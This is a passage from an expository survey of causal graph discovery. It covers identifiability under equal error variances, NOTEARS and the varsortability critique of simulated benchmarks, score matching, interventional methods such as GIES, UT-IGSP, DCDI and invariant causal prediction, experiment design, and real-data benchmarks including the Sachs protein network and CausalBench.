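None of the three methods works for a linear model with normal disturbances. But Peters and Bühlmann (2012) found in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that the graph of such a model is still identifiable if all the disturbances have the same variance and the model omits no common cause.

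Suppose again that Y = X + E, but X and E are now normal, each with variance 1. The reverse equation, X = Y/2 + residual, fits the data perfectly, but its two disturbances, Y and the residual, would have variances of 2 and 1/2. If we know that the two disturbances have equal variances, the arrow must run from X to Y.

This method does not need faithfulness either. Peters and Bühlmann simulated a model in which X₁ has an effect of −1 on X₂, and both have an effect of 1 on X₃, so the direct and indirect effects of X₁ on X₃ cancel. PC and GES got the graph wrong in all 100 datasets, while a search that assumed equal error variances got it right every time. The search still did well when the variances were moderately unequal, and it did no worse than PC when they were very unequal. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019)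 extends the theorem to some models with unequal variances.

The assumption is plausible when all the variables are of one kind, such as the same measurement at several places. It makes little sense for a graph that mixes incomes, temperatures and test scores, because changing the units of one variable changes the variance of its disturbance.

### Searching without a search

All of these results determine which graph is right given enough data, but an algorithm still has to find it. GES changes one link at a time. NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, adjusts all the coefficients at once, as programs do when training neural networks.

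It stores the coefficients in a table, or matrix, W, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of variable i on variable j, with 0 for no arrow. It then looks for the W that predicts each variable best from its parents, as measured by squared error, plus an optional penalty that favours few arrows. Without a further condition, the best W would have every variable predicting every other. Whether a graph has a loop is a yes-or-no matter, so it gives a numerical optimiser no indication of which way to move. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function that is zero exactly when there are no loops:

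tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is W with every entry squared, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The matrix exponential of a matrix M is

exp(M) = I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the entries of M are 0 or 1, the diagonal of Mᵏ counts the routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself. A graph without loops has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace, which is then d. Every loop adds something positive. Squaring the coefficients prevents loops with positive and negative products from cancelling each other.

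Two variables are enough to check this. With a single arrow of weight 1, M has one entry of 1 off the diagonal, M² is zero, and the trace is 2, so the function equals 2 − 2 = 0. With arrows of weight 1 in both directions, M² is the identity matrix, and so are M⁴, M⁶ and so on. The function is then

2 × (1/2! + 1/4! + 1/6! + …) ≈ 1.09

If both weights are 0.5, the function falls to about 0.06. The optimiser can therefore start with weak loops and raise the penalty on them until the function is almost zero. It then deletes all coefficients below a threshold.

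The program is about 50 lines long. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations it came closer to the true graph than a fast version of GES, especially when the graph had many arrows. They acknowledged that it can stop at a solution that is only locally best, but on graphs of ten variables its scores were close to the best possible. Its many successors include versions for nonlinear effects, time series and experimental data. One of them, GOLEM, replaced the squared error with a likelihood, and another, DAGMA, replaced the exponential with the logarithm of a determinant.

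### Sorting by variance

The success of NOTEARS was somewhat surprising. In linear models with normal noise, the data should reveal only the graph's equivalence class unless the noise variances are equal, yet NOTEARS and GOLEM often recovered the whole graph when the variances were unequal. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of this success to the way researchers generate test data.

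In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. In a chain where every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. Simulations usually draw positive or negative coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these absolute values are larger than 1, which makes the variances grow even faster.

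Squared error reflects this pattern. For a pair of variables, a graph's total squared error is the variance of the cause plus the variance of the residual. If Y = X + E, and X and E each have variance 1, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 for the correct arrow, from X to Y, and 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 for the reverse. Now suppose someone records X in millimetres instead of the centimetres used in the simulation.

| Data | Error for X → Y | Error for Y → X | Preferred arrow |
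|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 2 | 2.5 | X → Y |
| X multiplied by 10 | 101 | 52 | Y → X |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Neither |

The choice of units decides the direction of the arrow.

Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern by "varsortability", the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. Sorting by variance recovers the causal order perfectly when varsortability is 1 and does no better than chance when it is 0.5. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in the standard simulations. The team then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it, keeping only the useful predictors. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. When the team rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM did far worse, as did the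 simple program. Marcus Kaiser and Maksim Sipos independently reported the same drop for NOTEARS that year. Methods such as PC, GES and DirectLiNGAM do not use the scale of the data, so they do not benefit from this pattern.

In defense of NOTEARS, the scale is legitimate evidence when the disturbances have equal variances, as Peters and Bühlmann proved. Reisach and colleagues agree that analysts should use the variances wherever there is reason to think they carry causal information, but analysts rarely have such a reason. On a well-known set of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57. The criticism undermines the evidence that these programs would find causal graphs in real data, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of the constraint.

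### Can rescaling repair the benchmarks?

Rescaling simulated data does not remove every clue to the causal order. In the chain with coefficients and noise variances of 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, and rescaling does not change them. They rise along the causal order because each variable inherits more variance than the one before it, while the variance of the added noise stays the same. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing a chain's direction from such a rise beats chance, even though the chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. A 2023 follow-up found that in large simulated graphs the later variables become almost completely predictable from the others, which also reveals the order. Several groups have since proposed ways of generating data without these patterns.

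A third clue lies in the graphs themselves. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) counts each variable's "relatives", which are the variable itself, its ancestors and all their descendants. If the data are faithful, these are the variables it is correlated with. In the pavement example without the season, rain is correlated with wetness and slipperiness but not with the sprinkler, while wetness is correlated with all three other variables. The number of relatives never falls from a cause to its effect. In the random graphs that most studies use, with one to five arrows per variable, it usually rises, so sorting variables by this number works very well whatever their units.

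Using this clue is less unfair than using the variances, because it consists of the same independences that PC uses. But it shows another weakness in the benchmarks. If the number of relatives rises at every step, the equivalence class contains only one graph, so independence tests can orient every arrow. Reisach and colleagues found that a good algorithm for finding equivalence classes recovered the whole graph almost perfectly in such simulations. Such a benchmark hardly tests the ability that LiNGAM and similar methods were meant to add. Graphs from real applications score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 again means chance.

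Newer methods depend less on scale but are still affected by it. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) tests two versions of CoLiDE, a continuous method, by counting how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. Rescaling raised the count from 12.8 to 18.8 for one version and from 14.9 to 19.5 for the other, while GES stayed at 14.9. The article describes rescaling as a nonlinear transformation that can hurt methods designed for linear models. That seems a weak defence, since dividing a variable by a constant leaves linear equations linear and changes only the variances.

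Other researchers now run the sorting programs as a standard comparison. In *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026), a new method beat variance sorting in three of four settings with 500 variables. Real-world graphs were much harder to sort than simulated ones. *Composable Causality* (2026), a collection of simulated time series, still had an average varsortability of 0.93 before rescaling. It now includes rescaled versions and lists the varsortability of every dataset, so users can see how much of a result might come from sorting.

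### Score matching

In *Score matching enables causal discovery of nonlinear additive noise models* (2022), Rolland, Cevher and colleagues found another way to avoid searching through graphs. The "score" here is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density in the direction of each variable, not a rating of a graph. Machine-learning researchers already had good methods for estimating it because some image generators depend on it.

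The method looks for a leaf, a variable that affects no other. Suppose that Y = X² + E, where X and E are normal with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is

−x²/2 − (y − x²)²/2

Its slope in the direction of y is −(y − x²), and the slope of that slope is −1 everywhere. For x, this second slope is −1 + 2y − 6x², which changes from point to point. Rolland and colleagues proved that for nonlinear effects with normal noise, the second slope is constant for leaves and for no other variable. The program therefore finds the variable whose second slope varies least, puts it last in the causal order, removes it from the data and repeats. Once it has the order, it uses regression to decide which arrows to keep. With 20 variables, the program was about ten times as fast as CAM, an earlier method that searches for the order.

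The test cannot reveal the arrow's direction when the relationship is a straight line, because both second slopes are constant. If Y = X + E, for example, they are −2 for x and −1 for y.

In principle the units do not matter, because changing them only multiplies each second slope by a constant. In a finite sample, however, no estimate is perfectly constant, so the program picks the variable whose estimated second slope varies least. Recording a variable in smaller units makes its numbers larger and its slopes smaller, so it looks more like a leaf. Simulated data whose variances grow towards the leaves would therefore tend to favour this method too, unless the researcher rescales the variables.

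Later work has relaxed the assumption of normal noise. *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026) describes a test that allows other distributions. The test regresses a variable on all the others and checks whether the residual alone can predict the variable's score, as it must if the variable is a leaf. The paper also adapts score matching to samples distorted by how cases were selected. Such selection can create dependences, as the bell did between the two coins. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) extends the approach to linear models and hidden variables, and *Discrete Score Matching Enables Causal Discovery from Count Data* (2026) extends it to counts, whose distributions have no slopes in the ordinary sense.

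## What do interventions add to the learning of causal graphs?

Every method in the previous section relies on an assumption about the equations or the noise. An experiment can determine the direction of an arrow without such an assumption. Suppose X and Y are correlated and have no hidden common cause, so the graph is either X → Y or Y → X. If someone sets X at random and Y still varies with it, X causes Y. If Y no longer varies with X, then Y causes X, because setting X has cut the arrow from Y to X.

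Spirtes, Scheines and colleagues, in *Causal Inference*, describe a collection of working torches, half of them switched on. In every torch, the switch is on exactly when the light is on. Turning the switch off puts out the light, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't move the switch.

We still need the earlier observations after the experiment. If we had only the data from setting X, and Y did not vary with it, Y might cause X or the two might be unconnected. We can rule out the second possibility only because we saw that X and Y were correlated when nobody interfered.

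### Scoring mixed data

In 1999 Cooper and Yoo showed how to combine both kinds of data in one score, in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*. The Bayesian score described earlier multiplies one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. When an experimenter sets a variable, its value carries no information about its usual causes. Cooper and Yoo therefore leave that case out of the variable's own factors but still count it in the factors of the other variables. The same deletion turns the ordinary factorisation into the truncated one.

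Take the earlier group of ten students, in which four of the five with tutors passed an exam and one of the five without did. If the students chose for themselves whether to have a tutor, the graphs tutoring → results and results → tutoring both score 1/2,772 × 1/900. Now suppose the school assigned the tutors at random and got the same results. The factor for tutoring disappears, so tutoring → results scores 1/900, while the reversed graph and the graph with no arrow both score 1/2,772. If the three graphs were equally probable beforehand, their probabilities are now as follows (rounded):

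| Data | Tutoring → results | Results → tutoring | No arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten students observed | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Ten students assigned | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| Both groups together | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The observed students count against the graph with no arrow, and the assigned students count against the reversed one.

Cooper and Yoo tested the method on data simulated from ALARM, a network of 37 variables that an expert had built to model problems during anaesthesia. They took pairs of variables where one affected the other and the two had no common cause, and measured the probability the method assigned to the wrong graphs. That probability averaged 0.30 with 500 experimental cases, and adding 500 observational cases lowered it to 0.21. With observational cases alone it was 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.67 of a blind guess, because many effects were so weak that the variables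 looked unrelated.

Observational data helped more in predicting the effects of interventions. With 50 experimental and 300 observational cases, the average error was 0.015, compared with 0.019 for 500 experimental cases alone. This is encouraging for medicine, where records are plentiful and trials are expensive. But the test excluded all pairs of variables with a common cause, which are the hard ones in medical records.

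### How many experiments does a graph need?

In 2005 Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to learn a whole graph. What an experiment shows about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it sets:

- If it sets neither, independence tests show whether an arrow joins them, but not always which way it points.
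- If it sets one, the tests show whether that variable directly affects the other. They cannot show an arrow in the opposite direction, because the experiment has cut it.
- If it sets both, it shows nothing about the connection between them.

To be sure about a pair of variables, a researcher therefore needs one experiment that sets only one of them and another that sets neither or only the other.

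If each experiment can set only one of eight variables, seven experiments that each set a different variable are enough to learn the causal graph. Together they set at least one variable in every pair, and the experiments on variables outside a pair show whether that pair is adjacent.

Four experiments are enough to learn the causal graph of eight variables if each experiment can set many variables at once, each independently at random. If the variables are numbered in binary from 000 to 111, the first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits.

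| Experiment | Variables set at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the first three experiments sets exactly one variable of each pair. But all three set variable 7, so none of them can show whether anything affects it. The fourth experiment, in which the researcher only observes, can show this. Without variable 7, three experiments would be enough.

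In general, N variables need N − 1 experiments if each experiment sets one variable, or log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down, if each can set as many as necessary. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments in the first case and 10 in the second. Eberhardt and colleagues also cover the cases in between. For example, eight variables need five experiments if each can set at most two.

These numbers are for the worst case, in which every pair of variables is adjacent and the researcher sets the variables in the least helpful order. The proofs assume no hidden common causes, no loops and no bias in how cases were selected. They also assume faithfulness, which is still needed with experiments. In the earlier example where two effects of the tax rate cancel, randomising the tax rate would wrongly suggest that it has no direct effect on revenue. The proofs also assume that every independence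 test gives the right answer. Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical", and ten experiments on 1,000 variables might each need an enormous sample.

### Interventional equivalence

Most researchers can't set every variable, so they need to know what a limited set of experiments can establish. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, extended Verma and Pearl's theorem to answer this. They assume that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment, and they count plain observation as an experiment that sets nothing. Two DAGs are then indistinguishable if and only if

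1. they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders, and
2. for every experiment, they still have the same adjacencies after we delete the arrows into the variables it sets.

The second condition means that an experiment always determines the direction of an arrow if it sets the variable at one end and not the other, because reversing the arrow would change which adjacencies remain after the deletion. The directions of other arrows may follow from these.

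Suppose observational data have shown that five variables form a line, A – B – C – D – E, with no colliders. Exactly one variable must then be the source, with all arrows pointing away from it, so the class has five members. Setting C has three possible outcomes:

- If both B and D respond, C is the source and we know the whole graph.
- If only D responds, the source is A or B.
- If only B responds, the source is D or E.

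At most two graphs remain, and we can decide between them by setting one more variable. The worst-case bound for five variables is four such experiments, so the observational data let us run two fewer. The choice of variable also matters, because four graphs would remain if we set E instead and D did not respond.

To learn such classes from data, Hauser and Bühlmann extended GES, the search that first adds links and then removes them. Their version, GIES (greedy interventional equivalence search), adds a third stage that reverses arrows, and repeats all three until none improves the score. It moves between interventional classes, so it treats indistinguishable graphs alike. In their simulations with few interventions, this worked much better than changing single arrows in individual DAGs. But *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff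 and Uhler, 2018) reports that GIES, unlike GES, is not guaranteed in general to find the right class, even with unlimited data.

### Interventions that are soft or miss their target

Hauser and Bühlmann's theorem assumes that an experiment cuts a variable off from all its causes. Biologists can do this by deleting a gene, but many of their techniques only make a gene less active, and it still responds to the genes that regulate it. This kind of intervention, which changes a variable's equation without removing its parents, is called a soft intervention.

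Yang and colleagues proved that soft interventions identify the same class as interventions that cut the arrows, as long as there are also observational data. Their proof adds a node for each experiment, which distinguishes the two directions of an arrow just as Dawid's node does in the example of fire and smoke. If B → A, a soft intervention on B normally changes the distribution of A but not how A depends on B. If A → B, it leaves the distribution of A unchanged and changes how B depends on A.

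Soft interventions on A and B can't settle the direction of the arrow between them without observational data, meaning data from the undisturbed system. With only one soft intervention on each variable, both A → B and B → A fit. Two interventions that cut the arrows into their targets would be enough without observational data.

Gene-editing tools sometimes cut DNA in places nobody intended, and a program that relies on the experimenter's list of targets will then draw wrong conclusions. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, deal with this by searching over orderings, or permutations, of the variables. For each ordering, their program UT-IGSP draws arrows from earlier to later variables wherever the data show that one is necessary. It then scores the ordering by adding the number of arrows to the number of apparent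 targets, which are the variables whose dependence on their parents differs between the experimental and observational data. The program moves from one ordering to another as long as this lowers the score.

Suppose B = A + noise, where A and the noise are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. An experiment has raised B by 2, but no one knows which variable it acted on.

| Ordering | Arrow | What the experiment changed | Score |
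|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A → B | B is 2 higher at any given value of A | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, A | B → A | B is 2 higher on average, and A is 1 lower at any given value of B | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The correct ordering needs only one target, so the program finds both the direction of the arrow and the variable that the experiment changed.

This can fail when changes cancel. In an example from Squires and colleagues, the experiment halves the effect of A on B and raises the variance of the noise from 1 to 1.75. The variance of B is then 0.25 + 1.75 = 2, the same as before, so B looks untouched. The wrong ordering also needs only one target, A, and no method can tell the two graphs apart. Squires and colleagues have to assume that such cancellations do not happen, a form of faithfulness. In simulations with 20 variables and up to three unintended targets per experiment, their program did better than GIES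 even when there were no unintended targets, and GIES's results quickly worsened as the number of unintended targets grew.

The following year, *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) introduced DCDI, which applies the same principle using neural networks to describe how each variable depends on its parents. A variable keeps the same network in every experiment that does not target it, and gets a separate one in each experiment that does. A graph therefore fits well only if each variable depends on its parents in the same way across all the experiments that do not target it. Training pushes the probability of each possible arrow towards 0 or 1, under the NOTEARS constraint that forbids loops. If the targets are unknown, DCDI learns a probability for each possible target in the same way, with a penalty on every target it adds.

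Brouillard and colleagues proved that the graph with the best score belongs to the right class, and that the program can also recover unknown targets if it is told which dataset is observational. The theorem requires unlimited data, a form of faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and training may not find the best-scoring graph. In simulations with 10 and 20 variables, DCDI did best on graphs with many arrows. GIES, which assumes linear effects, often did best when the effects were linear.

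Both programs can identify unknown targets only among the measured variables. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an invented example where this matters. Researchers measure total cholesterol, unaware that one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease and another prevents it. Two diets can bring total cholesterol to the same medium level, but one leaves people with an 80% risk of heart disease and the other with a 10% risk. A randomised trial of either diet would give a clear answer about "cholesterol", but the researchers could not tell from its data that the answer depended on the diet.

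### Invariant causal prediction

Often a researcher wants to know only the direct causes of one outcome, and has data from several settings without knowing exactly how they differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method for this situation. If nothing interferes with the outcome's own equation, the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting, or "environment". This is the property that Haavelmo's generation called autonomy. Earlier methods assumed it, whereas Peters and colleagues use it as a test:

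1. For every set of possible predictors, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of the outcome given those predictors is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the variables that belong to every set that passed.

Suppose hours of tutoring (X) affect a student's exam score (Y), which affects the student's confidence afterwards (Z):

Y = X + noise

Z = Y + noise

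In the first school, X and both noises are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The second school is the same except that every student gets 2 more units of tutoring.

| Predictors | Expected Y, first school | Expected Y, second school | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | No |
| X | X | X | Yes |
| Z | 2Z/3 | 2Z/3 + 2/3 | No |
| X and Z | (X + Z)/2 | (X + Z)/2 | Yes |

The sets {X} and {X, Z} pass (the spread of Y around their predictions is also the same in both schools). Only X belongs to both sets, so the method selects tutoring as a cause of the score. It leaves out confidence, which helps to predict the score but does not cause it.

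If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, the intersection can contain only true causes. So the probability of reporting any false cause is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables the environments changed. Graph-learning algorithms such as PC and GES have no comparable guarantee.

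The price is that the answer is often incomplete or empty. It is empty in three common situations:

- **There is only one environment.** Every set passes, including the empty one.
- **The environments differ only in ways that do not affect the outcome.** If the second school had raised students' confidence and not their hours of tutoring, exam scores would have been the same in both schools, so the empty set would pass.
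- **Two sets that pass have no member in common.** If vouchers affect scores only through hours of tutoring, and the second school simply hands out more vouchers, the hours alone pass and so do the vouchers alone.

With small samples the tests have little power, so more sets of variables pass and their intersection shrinks. An empty intersection therefore does not mean that none of the variables causes the outcome.

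The guarantee fails if an environment changes the outcome's own equation. If the second school had set an easier exam that raised all scores by 2, none of the four sets would pass with enough data, and in this case the researcher would notice the problem. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its predictors. It tests every set of predictors, which means over a million tests for 20 predictors.

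### Choosing the next experiment

When experiments are expensive, it makes sense to choose each one based on the results so far. In 2001 Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, and independently Kevin Murphy, asked which variable a researcher should set next, given a probability for each possible graph. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017), Tong and Koller chose the experiment they expected to most reduce uncertainty about the directions of the arrows. Murphy instead used the expected change in the probabilities of whole graphs.

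In the line of five variables, for example, suppose each variable is equally likely to be the source. Setting C then leaves one graph with probability 1/5 and two graphs with probability 4/5, an average of 1.8. Setting B leaves 2.2 on average and setting E leaves 3.4, so C is the best choice.

This calculation assumes that each experiment gives a conclusive answer. Hauser and Bühlmann tested what happens when it does not, in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (2012). With perfect information, their strategies clearly beat choosing variables at random. In simulations with 30 variables, they still did better with 5,000 cases per experiment, but with 500 cases they did not significantly beat an improved form of random choice. A researcher with small samples may therefore gain more from extra cases than from a better choice of experiment. But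 results vary with the setting. In an early test on the ALARM network, *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* reported considerably fewer wrong arrows with deliberately chosen experiments than with random ones.

Later researchers extended the idea to new kinds of models. *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (2021) adapts DCDI to choose its targets instead of receiving random ones. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) covers systems with feedback loops and picks each experiment to eliminate as many candidate graphs as possible. After each round of results, *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) solves a new integer programming problem, which is a search for the best whole-number solution. Where experiments are impossible, a program can question an expert instead, as in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026).

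All of these follow a rule that a person wrote. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a program to develop its own strategy by comparing pairs of possible interventions. They used comparisons because any experiment can add less as knowledge grows, but it is still clear which of two is better. On simulated systems of five variables, the program's median loss, a measure of its remaining error, was 0.61, against 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method with the same number of interventions. The program also learned to concentrate its interventions on the parents of colliders, which are variables with several causes. Colliders take more data to learn because their response depends on the combination of their causes.

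Most of these methods work to a fixed budget and do not determine when the evidence is sufficient. In *FOCUS*, Xu and Zhang (2026) address this for linear models with normal noise, starting with no data. After each new case, their program estimates the model and finds the alternative model that is hardest to distinguish from it, which may have a different graph or just a noticeably different coefficient. It then favours the experiments that best separate the two, while still trying every experiment from time to time. Xu and Zhang proved that the program needs to set a variable only to its lowest or highest allowed value, so with ten variables it has 21 options, including plain observation.

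The program stops when the probability of a wrong graph or an inaccurate coefficient is below a chosen limit. The average number of cases it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1 divided by that limit, so lowering the limit from 10% to 1% about doubles the number. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the researcher to know in advance a minimum strength for every arrow in the graph, because even with experiments, no fixed number of cases can rule out an arrow that may be arbitrarily weak. Strong faithfulness is a similar requirement for observational data.

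## How well does learning causal graphs work on real data?

To test a causal discovery algorithm on real data, researchers need to know the right answer from some other source. Simulated data come with the right answer but can make the task too easy, as the success of sorting by variance showed. For real data, researchers have relied on earlier laboratory work, pairs of variables whose causal direction is obvious, machines built for the purpose, and experiments whose results were not given to the algorithm.

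### A protein network in immune cells

The best-known test is in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (Sachs, Perez and colleagues, 2005), which studied how signals travel inside human T cells, a type of immune cell. Proteins often pass on a signal by attaching phosphate groups to one another. The team measured 11 signalling molecules in each of 5,400 cells across nine conditions. Some conditions stimulated the cells in general, and others used a chemical to activate or inhibit a particular molecule. A program then searched for high-scoring Bayesian networks, and the team kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 such networks.

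This left 17 arrows. Fifteen matched well-established connections, although one of those pointed the wrong way, and the other two had each appeared in at least one earlier report. The program missed three of the 18 established connections. Drawing 17 arrows at random from the 110 possible would match about three of the 18 on average, so the program did far better than chance.

One of the two less established arrows ran from a protein called Erk to another called Akt. The graph therefore predicted that inhibiting Erk would affect Akt but not PKA, a third protein whose activity is correlated with Erk's. The team blocked production of Erk1, one of two forms of Erk, and found that Akt activity fell while PKA showed no clear change. Blocking the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt. The Erk1 result is better evidence for the graph than its match with the literature, because the experiment came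 after the prediction.

The interventions were essential. When the team gave the program only 1,200 cells from conditions without targeted interventions, it found ten links but could not orient any of them.

Many researchers have since scored their algorithms against this network, but nobody knows the true network. *Causal Preference Elicitation* uses a reference graph with 17 arrows, while *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses one with 20. The biologists' version contains a loop between the molecules PIP2 and PIP3, which no DAG can represent. It also has an arrow from Raf to Mek, but *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) reports that many methods find the arrow reversed.

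The data also have problems. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) found that 848 measurements of Raf and Mek under one condition were identical to those under another. The paper's best acyclic graph resembled the accepted network less than Sachs and colleagues' graph did, but its unexpected arrows explained the data quite well. The accepted network may also be wrong for these cells, since biologists assembled it from studies of many cell types. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* showed experimentally that such networks differ between biological contexts.

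A mismatch with the reference graph can therefore result from a problem with the algorithm, the data or the reference graph itself. If one algorithm matches one or two more arrows than another, that is very weak evidence that it is better.

### Pairs with a known direction

For some pairs of variables, we already know which one affects the other. A weather station's altitude affects its average temperature, for example, and not the other way round. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) collected 100 such pairs, now known as the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, from 37 data sets. They tested several methods on the 95 pairs in which each variable is a single number. The additive noise method, one of the best, got 63% of the directions right, give or take 10 percentage points. Tossing a coin would get 50% right, and Mooij and colleagues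 concluded that they would need more pairs for a statistically significant result.

A later method, in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), also assumes additive noise but leaves a pair undecided unless one direction fits significantly better. On 98 of the pairs, it was right about 70% of the time when it did decide. The undecided pairs had an average correlation of 0.49, which the paper describes as a sign of a strong linear relationship. In theory, the direction of a linear relationship can't be determined this way if the data are normally distributed. At 70% accuracy, a graph with ten arrows oriented by this method would have about three wrong on average.

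### Machines with a known graph

In *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two physical systems whose causal relationships they understood. In the light tunnel, a coloured lamp shines through two rotating polarising filters onto light sensors. In the wind tunnel, two fans push air past pressure gauges. A small computer sets the controls and records up to millions of observations a day. The light tunnel has 41 numerical and categorical variables, and the wind tunnel has 32. The team derived each causal graph from the physics and checked it with randomised experiments.

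They then tried three algorithms. Two of them, GES on observational data from the light tunnel and UT-IGSP on data from interventions with unlabelled targets, found the strong linear effects of the lamp on the sensors and the electric current. Both did poorly on the effects of the filters and of some small additional lights. The light passing through the filters is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, so turning one filter 45 degrees in either direction from alignment halves the light. An algorithm that looks for linear effects can easily miss this. The small lights make a noticeable difference only when the main lamp is dim or the filters block it.

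The wind tunnel result is more worrying because PCMCI+, a relative of PC for data recorded over time, did about as well as random guessing even on the kind of data it was designed for. Gamella and colleagues see this as an example of how good results on simulated data can make researchers overconfident.

Later studies have used the same light tunnel:

- *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) allowed curved effects and recovered a graph of eight variables more accurately than its competitors, with between 200 and 800 observations.
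- *CausalSteward* (2026) used the language model GPT-5, which could also ask people about the variables and the apparatus. It found 89% of the true arrows and wrongly drew 4% of the absent ones.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because most possible arrows in a large graph are absent. With 41 variables there are 1,640 possible arrows, so 4% would mean about 60 false ones. *CausalSteward* reports that its graph was 76 changes away from the reference, and suggests that some of the extra arrows may be real effects that the reference omits. The program also used variable names and human answers, so the test doesn't measure learning from data alone. The apparatus and its graph have been public since 2024, so GPT-5's training data may have included them.

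The chambers are much simpler than a cell or an economy. Gamella and colleagues therefore offer them as a sanity check, in which failure is a reason to doubt a method but success doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

### Do interventions help with genes?

Biologists can now turn down one chosen gene in each of many thousands of cells and measure how active the other genes are. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) turned two such experiments into a test. Each experiment covers about 163,000 human cells, including about 11,000 with no gene turned down. The experimenters targeted 622 genes in one cell line, K562, and 383 in the other, RPE1.

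Nobody knows the true graph here either, so Chevalley and colleagues held out a fifth of the cells and used them to check the learned graph in two ways. The first measure, the average shift, takes each arrow from a gene A to a gene B and averages the distance between B's distribution in cells where A is turned down and its distribution in undisturbed cells. The second, the false omission rate, is the share of pairs with no path from A to B in the graph where turning down A significantly changes B.

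In theory, methods with access to interventional data should win. In the first round of tests they did not, and GIES did no better than GES, its counterpart for observational data. The team then held a public contest for methods that made better use of the interventions. Its 2025 article, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, gives these results for K562:

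| Method | Interventional data? | Average shift (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 | 18.5% |
| Sorting by variance | No | 0.161 | 17.1% |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 12.2% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 18.2% |
| DCDI | Yes | 0.183 | 18.2% |
| Guanlab (contest) | Yes | 0.386 | 14.2% |
| Mean Difference (contest) | Yes | 0.442 | 13.4% |

GRNBoost is an established gene-network program that does not come from causal theory. The contest methods have several versions, and the table shows the versions that keep the 5,000 highest-ranked arrows.

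So the best methods that use interventional data now beat those that don't. But Mean Difference is hardly a graph-learning algorithm. It draws an arrow from A to B if turning down A changes the average activity of B by a large amount. This is close to what the average shift measures, so Mean Difference is almost bound to score well on it. If A affects B and B affects C, it also tends to draw an arrow from A to C, which the average shift does not penalise.

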